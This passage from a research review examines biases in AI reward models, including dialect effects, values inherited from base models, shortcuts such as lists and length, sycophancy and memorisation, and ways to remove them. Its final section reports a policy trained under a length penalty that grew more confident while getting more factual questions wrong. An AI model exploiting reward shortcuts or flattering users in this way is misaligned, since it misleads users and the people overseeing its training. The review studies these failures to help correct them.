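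*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten newer reward models and found a less consistent pattern. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard American English and once with it in African American English. Eight models gave noticeably different scores, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. Averaged over the models, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems, while the African American English version scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. These task effects were all small. The gap also reversed between two models from the research institute Ai2, one built on a base version of Llama and the other on an instruction-tuned version.

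The result differed again when the reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They gave higher scores to words found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", than to words found only in standard texts, such as "regardless". These words differ in meaning as well as dialect, so the result doesn't show that the models generally score the dialect higher.

The earlier finding probably matters more for what an assistant learns to write, because it comes from comparing two replies to the same prompt, as training does. Elle's reasoning test compares scores across two different prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the difference between those scores. The test does show that a reward model's output can shift with dialect when the meaning stays the same, and that a developer could not correct this by adding a fixed bonus for one dialect.

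### Are preferences the right thing to aggregate?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a perfect combination of preferences would be the wrong target, because preferences do not adequately represent values.

Their first reason is that a preference only ranks two options. People form preferences by applying richer ideas, such as honesty, humour or health. One annotator might choose the milder of two jokes because it is funnier, and another because it is less cruel. They give the same label but would disagree about a joke that was both funny and cruel. A model that learns only the ranking has no sound basis for extending it to new cases.

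Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone might have to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. They may find neither option better but not consider them equal either, since a slightly higher salary in the second country would not make them prefer it. With a single score, one option must rank above the other or the two must tie.

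What people prefer can differ from what they think is right. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, yet agree that authors should have a veto. If most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, training an assistant on their combined preferences will reproduce that failure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some preferences through their interactions with AI systems, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want.

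The best defense of preference learning is that it can treat preferences as evidence rather than as values. When Anthropic asked workers which reply was more helpful and honest, it wanted to know how well the replies met a standard, not what the workers wanted for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They describe such labels as judgments of whether something is good of its kind, and they think a single score is acceptable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort.

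I find this reply convincing for tasks with a clear standard, but less so for a general-purpose assistant, which has to weigh many standards at once.

 It is weakest for data like Chatbot Arena's, whose voters received no standard at all.

Treating labels as evidence also changes how we should interpret disagreement. If annotators disagree about whether an answer contains a factual error, some of them are wrong, and pooling their labels helps cancel the mistakes. If they disagree about whether a joke is funny, it's possible that none of them is wrong. If they disagree about whether the joke demeans a minority, members of that minority may be better judges than the majority, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected.

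They ultimately want the affected parties to negotiate a standard for each role an AI system fills. *Position* (2026), which also rejects preference matching, objects that negotiators with harmful values could write those values into the standard. The paper proposes a fixed minimum that no negotiation can override, though someone would still have to choose that minimum.

### Averaging, personalising and voting

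Suppose the users who ask for the political joke are divided the same way as the annotators. The table shows how four methods would serve them.

| Method | Answer given | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One averaged score, strong optimisation | B | 45% | 0% |
| Majority vote | A | 55% | 45% |
| Random choice in proportion to support | A 55% of the time, B 45% | 51% | 25% |
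| Personalised reward models | Each user's favourite | 100% | 0% |

Averaging annotators' preferences takes little effort and works well when disagreement is mostly error. But the developer gives up control over whose preferences prevail, because the result depends on who labelled and which answers they compared.

Personalisation seems to be a good way to handle disagreement, but it assumes that the developer knows each user's tastes. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that individual users supply too few labels to train a separate model for each. Developers therefore learn a small set of common reward components and estimate each user's mix of them from a few of that user's choices. The benchmark Personalized RewardBench tests how well reward models capture individual preferences.

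Even if a personalised reward model predicted each user's preferences perfectly, users would no longer share a standard for what counts as a good answer. That hardly matters for jokes, but a user who likes flattery would get more of it, and a user who wants help with a crime would get a reward model that favours compliance. Some of the harm from those answers falls on other people, who have no say in them.

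Explicit voting rules make the developer's choice visible. The Copeland rule, for example, ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority, minus how many beat it. Under this rule A wins, although 45% of users like it least. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers can compute this ranking from the comparison data they already collect.

Majority rule can also fail to produce a winner. If a third of annotators rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then each answer loses to another by two to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, for a random model of people's preferences, that such a cycle becomes almost certain somewhere in the rankings as the number of answers grows. But one answer may still beat all the others even if there is a cycle further down. When no answer does,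 *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for choosing at random with carefully set odds.

A developer who wants to protect minorities has to give up strict majority rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that no method can both guarantee each group influence in proportion to its size and always choose an answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote. In the joke example, these requirements conflict because B must get some share of the answers under the first but none under the second.

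The voting rule may still matter less than the choice of voters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes juries of personalised reward models representing people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The researchers combined each jury's ballots under four voting rules. In seven of nine cases, a jury from one century picked the same answer under every rule. On most questions, juries from different centuries picked different answers whichever rule the researchers used.

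## How much does the base model decide?

Before a reward model learns from any labels, its base model has picked up associations and leanings from a vast amount of text. So reward models built on different base models may score the same answers differently.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to look for such differences, called exhaustive token search. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word, but sometimes an emoji or a piece of code. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. The researchers took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and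 sorted the results.

The search finds the best and worst one-token answers with certainty, and nobody has to guess in advance which answers will score well. It needs only the reward model's scores, whereas some other methods examine the model's internal activity. Longer answers are impractical to search this way, because Llama's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama-based model put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to stray code.

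A single pair of models could differ by chance, so the researchers compared the rankings of ten leading open reward models. Models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly, but their similar positions on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, could account for most of this pattern. In a regression on both factors, the coefficient was 0.05 for a shared base model and 0.69 for a similar leaderboard position. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-placed models all used the largest Gemma model.

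Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in at least seven of the ten models for each of three prompts. Annotators have no obvious reason to prefer common words, and the researchers suspect that the base model's estimates of how likely each word is influence the reward. The effect weakened for the two positive prompts once they controlled for each word's emotional tone.

### Agency and communion

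In 2026, Christian and colleagues, largely the same team, set out to measure the difference between "love" and "freedom" properly, using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated for studying human language. The main list covers agency and communion, two broad dimensions known as the Big Two. Agency concerns individual goals and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion concerns relationships and includes "love", "family" and "friendship".

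The study tested ten open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in slightly different wordings such as "the greatest thing in the world" and "the best thing of all time". For each model and prompt, the study calculated the median rank of the words in each category.

When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing, whereas a model that simply gave high scores to agency words would have ranked them high for both questions.

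The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a great deal.

The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most when a policy trains against the scores. On average, the top ten tokens of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those of the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

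Christian and colleagues also tried a list based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both questions, which looks more like a tendency to rank certain words higher than a difference in values.

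These ten models differ in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. Size could explain part of the gap, so the researchers looked at the base models themselves.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the base models are responsible, the same leanings should appear before any reward training. Christian and colleagues recorded the probabilities that small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 gave to 82 nouns from the Big Two list as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. Both the versions trained to follow instructions and the purely pretrained versions showed this difference, so it predates any training on human preferences.

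The team then looked for the largest differences across the whole vocabulary. The implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is the log ratio of their probabilities. Ranking tokens by this raw ratio is useless in practice, because the largest ratios often belong to tokens that neither model would ever write. The invented numbers below show the problem.

| Answer | Gemma's probability (p) | Llama's probability (q) | Raw log ratio | Weighted score |
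|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 5% | 40% | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 60% | 10% | −1.8 | −0.63 |
| Scrap of code | 10^−18 | 10^−12 | 13.8 | almost 0 |

By the raw ratio, the scrap of code is what Llama most favours relative to Gemma. The researchers fixed this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

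A token now gets a large score only if at least one of the models is fairly likely to write it. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every score but doesn't change its size. Weighting by only one model's probability would make the rankings depend on which model came first.

To check that the measure could detect a known change in values, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer such prompts with ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". They compared the copy with the original using eight candidate measures, and the mixture-weighted version tied for best at recovering the ten words. The test was easy because the copy had gone through its 360 training examples 50 times, but several of the other measures still did worse.

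"Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 shared tokens on the measure comparing the small Gemma and Llama models. "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. The team repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair.

The gap between the two words also grew with model size in nearly every case. Christian and colleagues infer that the effect may strengthen as models get larger. But the score depends on the probabilities as well as their ratio, so it also rises if larger models concentrate more of their probability on their most likely answer.

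### Identical labels, different base models

To find out how much of the difference survives preference training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using the same preference pairs and settings and the standard Bradley–Terry loss. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 pairs. They also drew sets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on each copy.

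In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few saved copies. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". Both models' rankings of the two categories settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained between the models.

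A reward model probably keeps its original leaning on freedom and love partly because few preference pairs involve those values. Annotators who compare two recipes or two pieces of code reveal nothing about freedom and love, so the model can learn to predict their choices well without changing that leaning. This explanation is untested, and Christian and colleagues do not establish exactly how a reward model inherits its values.

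Runs with more pairs ended with a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce it substantially. The choice of dataset made little difference. Runs with more pairs also have more training steps, but extra steps alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since it held steady through most of the Skywork run.

The figure of 100,000 applies only to this pair of base models. The team also trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and these favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based models. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during the Skywork run, and it remained at the largest data size. According to the paper's main text, the gap between Qwen and Gemma also persisted, but the appendix mentions only Llama.

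The researchers also tested two reward models from another team, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, and still found a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a different method, which keeps the part of the model that predicts text and adds a penalty during training if its predictions get worse. This may preserve the base model's leanings as well as its writing ability. Without a matching pair of models trained in the standard way on as much data, we can't tell whether the method caused the gap to persist.

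### How far one-word answers can be trusted

Annotators rarely compare one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever, so the reward model has to extrapolate far from its training data to score them. The base model presumably matters most in such cases. It could have much less influence on the score of an ordinary answer, such as an explanation of why bread rises.

A high score for the word "freedom" may also be weak evidence of how a reward model scores longer advice. If a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to care for a parent, a Llama-based reward model might favour answers that stress the user's independence, but nobody has shown that it does. In 2025, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but this extends the result only slightly. They haven't trained assistants against the different reward models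 to see whether the assistants' values differ.

The training runs used small models and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which might leave more of the base model intact. The evidence covers three model families, all of which now have newer versions. Still, it shows that identical labels can produce reward models with different leanings, and that the difference matches one already present in the base models. The size of the effect in a big commercial reward model is unknown.

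### Other traits

Evidence on other traits suggests that the base model's influence varies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that one developer had trained by the same process on different base models. They used questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The Llama-based model then preferred the wrong answer 31% of the time, and a Qwen-based model of the same size did so 24% of the time. A reward model from Ai2, also built on a Llama model of that size, preferred the wrong answer 58% of the time. For this kind of sycophancy, the developer's training made more difference than the base model.

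The base model seems to matter more for confidence, though with so few models this is only suggestive. The researchers labeled each correct answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models gave higher scores to higher confidence on questions they got right. The correlation was 0.35 for the Llama-based model and 0.27 for Ai2's, but only 0.18 for the Qwen-based one.

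Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a cleaner experiment on ordinary language models. They trained each of two pretrained models separately on two sets of instructions with example answers, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number. The trained models' bias patterns grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. On a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Both groupings are loose, and the two pretrained models also differed in architecture. But the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

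Changing only the random seed can noticeably shift the size of a bias. The data-quantity experiments on reward models appear to use a single run for each setting, so the threshold of 100,000 pairs is quite uncertain.

### Evidence from assistants

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, looked for the base model's influence in policies. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Inside you are many wolves*.) They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five. The models chose among eight phrases, including tactful ones such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a psychological model of politeness to these choices to estimate how much weight a speaker gives to being informative, being kind, and seeming informative or kind.

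The researchers trained policies in eight ways, combining two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets (HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback) and two training methods (DPO and PPO). The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did under every combination of dataset and method. HH-RLHF led both models to put more weight on kindness, and UltraFeedback led both to put more weight on information, but a gap remained between the models, much like the gap between the reward models.

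In one exception, all four policies trained with PPO converged on a similar balance between seeming informative and seeming kind, possibly because they had all trained against the same reward model. The study covers one narrow social situation. Its starting models had also already learned to follow instructions, so the differences could come from their developers' later training as well as from pretraining.

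Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, suggest that this later training matters a lot. They started with versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 that had only been pretrained, and tracked the models' stances on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. With one dataset, a Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. With another, it rose by 1 point, and the model became more supportive of immigration.

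Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method raised support by 27 points on climate change. They found that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in style. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. PPO still had almost no effect, probably because it penalizes moving away from the starting model.

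Training directly on opinions can largely override the base model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions where the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. The training mixtures ranged from entirely one group's answers to entirely the other's. Among the questions where a Llama model's answer matched one party's, the share that matched the Democrats' ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mixture. The models' answers were usually more lopsided than the training data, and how much more depended more on the choice and order of training methods than on the base model.

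An existing leaning was still hard to remove with preference pairs. When Liu and colleagues used DPO to train models on balanced pairs, those that already favoured one party stayed close to where they had started. Training on balanced example answers brought them back to the middle. A developer who relies on preference pairs to correct an inherited leaning may therefore need data that deliberately pushes against it.

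### When the base model counts twice

Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same base model, so any leaning in the base model can affect the result twice. Suppose a base model is three times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and a reward model built from it scores "freedom" 1 point higher. By the formula for the best policy, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, to about 8 to 1. If the reward model scored "love" 1 point higher instead, the odds would fall to about 1.1 to 1. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't correct the leaning, because it keeps the policy close to the model the leaning came from.

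Using a different base model for the reward model might offset the leaning, but it can make training less effective. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO gave significantly worse results when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even when the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

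## Which shortcuts do reward models learn?

Some of a reward model's biases come from its base model, and others come from incidental patterns in the preference data. Good answers often share features that do not make them good. For example, they may be longer than poor answers, use more lists or sound more confident. A reward model can predict many of the annotators' choices from these features alone, which researchers call learning a shortcut.

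### How a list can stand in for quality

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs in which only one answer uses a list, and the answer with the list wins 655 times. Annotators who reward accuracy and don't care about lists could produce this result if the more accurate answers use lists more often.

At the start of training, the reward model gives both answers in a pair about the same score. Training raises the score for lists whenever a list wins and lowers it whenever a list loses, by equal amounts at this stage. Lists win 310 more comparisons than they lose, so their score rises. If the model uses no other information, it settles on scoring the list 0.64 points higher, which means it predicts a 65.5% chance that the list wins. The average training loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64.

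A reward model that ignored lists and judged by accuracy, picking the winner 65.5% of the time, would lower its loss by the same amount as one that relied on lists. The loss doesn't favour accuracy over lists, and lists are much easier to detect because judging accuracy takes knowledge of the subject. A model that can partly judge accuracy will still use lists, because they improve its guess whenever it can't tell which answer is right.

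More data of the same kind does not help. In 10,000 such pairs, the answer with a list would win about 6,550 times, and the model would still learn to add 0.64 points for a list. The training data must include pairs in which the answer with a list is not the more accurate one.

A feature can affect a reward model's scores even if answers with that feature win exactly half the time. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes how this happens when style and content are correlated across pairs. Suppose answers with lists win mainly when they are far better than the other answer, and lose mainly when the two are close in quality. A model that scores quality already predicts the first group of pairs well, so it learns to penalise lists because doing so lowers its loss on the close pairs.

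Shortcuts are easiest to learn when the preferred answers all come from one model and the rejected answers from another. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that, for some pairs of models, length alone was enough to distinguish the answers. For another pair, whose answers were similar in length, a simple classifier could tell them apart by formatting such as bold type and hash marks. Training on that pair's answers gave poor results, although the study did not establish that the formatting was the cause.

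### Pairs that differ in one feature

To measure how much a reward model relies on a feature, researchers need pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), technical jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

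The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those questions required expertise in language processing.

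The team then scored the pairs with four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, the models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, whereas people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models scored the answer with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, and people preferred it 20.9% of the time. So the models showed almost no preference about jargon, which people clearly disliked.

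Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The vagueness result may partly reflect how the answers were structured, because in the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is divided under short headings and the specific one is in prose.

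The models' strongest preference was for structured answers, which they chose 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often. The models and people disagreed on about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. A strong preference for a surface feature is therefore not always a mistake, at least if human choices are the standard. However, the models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs because the two groups chose sycophantic answers in different cases.

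Another shortcut is to reward confident wording. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on short answers with and without the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

### Where the preferences might come from

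The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied were all trained on the Skywork preference collection, so the researchers checked 2,500 of its pairs for the same features. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

Most of these labels came from another reward model, though the researchers describe them as human choices. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources for the collection's first release; the tested models used a revised version. In the first release, a reward model called ArmoRM labelled about 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 about 10% and people about 17%. The imbalance may therefore reflect ArmoRM's scoring more than human taste.

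ArmoRM may not have rewarded lists themselves. In a separate test on pairs of answers that were identical except for a list, it preferred the answer with the list 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. If that result carries over to the Skywork pairs, lists were common among the winning answers because they appeared alongside something else that ArmoRM rewarded. A new reward model trained on those labels could still learn to reward lists.

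On the controlled pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models turn small imbalances in the data into exaggerated preferences. This is plausible, but the base models might already have had similar biases, so the comparison cannot show that the imbalances were the cause.

### Implanting a preference for lists

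A more direct test is to add a bias to the data and see whether the reward model learns it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, did this with bold type and lists. (They also ran the test on ArmoRM.)

The researchers started with UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except for the format, and labelled the formatted answer as the better one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs for each format. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted answer.

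| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preferred bold type | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Those pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 percentage points.

So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can lower its loss on them only by using that difference. The researchers had also removed every other example of the format from the data, so no other pairs counteracted the added ones. In an ordinary dataset, where answers with lists are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, the same number of added pairs would probably have less effect.

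The model trained on data without any bold type still preferred responses with bold type 57.5% of the time. With 200 test pairs, this is only just distinguishable from chance. If the preference is real, it presumably came from the base model, so deleting examples from the preference data would not remove it.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also lower its loss by memorising individual preference pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measures this with counterfactual memorisation. A pair's score is the accuracy on that pair of reward models trained with it, minus the accuracy of those trained without it. If 19 of 20 models trained with a pair predict its label correctly, but only one of five trained without it does, the score is 95% minus 20%, or 75 percentage points.

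A low score can mean that the models always or never predict the pair correctly, so the researchers also analysed the two accuracies separately.

They trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They held out all of an annotator's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from their other choices.

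One dataset, PRISM, had 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, who rated answers from 1 to 100. The answers in the opening turn of each conversation came from a pool of 21 language models. The other dataset, the English part of Community Alignment, had 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, and a single Llama model wrote all the answers.

The researchers then described each pair using more than 80 features, such as differences in length, politeness and emotion, along with information about the annotators. They trained a small neural network to predict the accuracies and memorisation scores from this data, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

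**Easy pairs.** Much of what the models memorized was pairs in which people had a strong preference. In PRISM, the further apart a person's two ratings were, the better the models predicted the pair after training on it. For pairs held out of training, the gap in ratings made little difference except at the extremes. A model can still lower its loss a little by widening the gap between its scores on a pair it already predicts correctly. The researchers suspect that the models did this instead of learning what makes an answer clearly better. They argue that a good reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and memory for difficult ones.

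The training method may have contributed to the PRISM result. The loss included a margin for strength of preference, as Meta's did for Llama 2, which directly pushed the models to concentrate on pairs with a strong preference. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such margin. But annotators there only picked a favourite, so the researchers estimated strength of preference from prompts that several people had answered.

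Reward models can learn traces of how their dataset was made. In the PRISM dataset, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models never saw the names, but they could recognise the writing styles. They learned that some language models' answers usually win, so they did much worse on held-out pairs in which a less popular model had won, and could predict such pairs correctly only by memorising them. Fein and colleagues similarly found that reward models raise or lower an answer's score according to how closely it resembles a particular model's style.

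Reward models trained on the Community Alignment dataset memorised the choices of annotators with at most a secondary education, but predicted such choices poorly when they were held out of training. Nearly all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. The researchers found no difference between these annotators and the others in their English or the topics they discussed, and concluded that the models had memorised a trace of the recruitment.

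Another explanation is that these people had different preferences. They were about 14% of the annotators, so a model trained mostly on other people's choices might predict theirs poorly even if how they were recruited had not affected the data. Under either explanation, the reward model would serve similar users badly if it had not seen these annotators' choices.

The models relied more on simple features for unseen pairs than for training pairs. Length and complexity features contributed more than twice as much to accuracy on held-out PRISM pairs as on training pairs, and about twice as much in Community Alignment. The models tended to predict that the longer, more complex answer would win, and had to memorise the exceptions. In some of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the winning answer was a single word.

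The models also predicted that an answer that complied with the request would beat one that refused. This prediction is reasonable for most prompts but dangerous for harmful requests, where the refusal should win. Sycophancy contributed little overall. The models did noticeably worse on held-out pairs where only the winning answer adopted the user's framing without question, so they do not seem to have learned a general rule that such answers win.

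These reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted a set of added weights about 2% of that size. To study memorisation, the researchers trained the models for three times as long as they needed to reach their best accuracy on new pairs. After the full training, the models correctly predicted 63% of new labels in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. Developers would normally stop earlier, so their models would probably memorise less.

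Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. It memorised slightly more, did little better on unseen pairs, and relied on much the same features. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. A larger model may memorise more, but it may also judge quality better and so rely less on shortcuts. This experiment cannot show which effect is stronger. It does show that the datasets contain these shortcuts, so a larger model trained on the same pairs could also learn them.

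The results also show only correlations. The researchers did not, for instance, rewrite the answers in a uniform style to see whether the effect of model identity disappeared. Individual scores are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

### Retraining on counterexamples

If a shortcut comes from the data, developers can try to remove it by training on more data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, which was still labeled as rejected. They made 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual examples for each feature and trained the reward models further on them, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

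The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement.

| Feature | Preference for answers with the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
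| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

After retraining, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The intervals for the other three features include zero, so retraining may have reduced disagreement on them, increased it or left it unchanged.

The slight increases for structure and sycophancy, if real, can be explained by the added examples. The answer with the feature loses in every one, so the model learns to score the feature lower. This helps if the model gives the feature more weight than people do. But the reward models already gave structure about as much weight as people did, and sycophancy slightly less, so lowering the weight of either would move them away from human judgment.

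Developers of newer reward models may have overcorrected for the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models could choose a correct answer to a school mathematics problem over a wrong one of about 180 words. An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded to about 480 words. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, did worse when the correct answer was padded.

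### Ties and separate scores

One way to avoid overcorrection is to add ties, which are pairs with equally good content but different style, with the winner chosen at random. In the earlier example, lists won 655 of 1,000 pairs. After adding 1,000 ties, of which lists win half, they win 1,155 of 2,000, and a model that scored responses only by whether they contained a list would add 0.31 points for one instead of 0.64. Ties shrink the reward for a feature towards zero without making it negative. *Style-Debiased DPO* notes that ties leave the original imbalance in place. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the ties that most reduce reliance on the unwanted feature.

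Ties would still be the wrong remedy if people value the feature. A user who asks for a recipe probably wants the steps in a list, so a reward model that ignored lists would serve that user worse.

Deleting the affected data is simpler but can make the reward model less accurate. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every pair containing bold type or lists, they lost 57% of their data, and the model's accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They had more success training a model to output separate scores for quality and formatting, with a penalty if the quality score correlated with the amount of formatting. The preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, and for bold type from 89% to 50.5%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Fein and colleagues edited the internal activity of reward models after training, which worked for some shortcuts but not for sycophancy.

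### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing a single shortcut may lead a policy to exploit a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a leading reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. They ran the training four times at each of three settings, one without the penalty.

The penalty reduced average length from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

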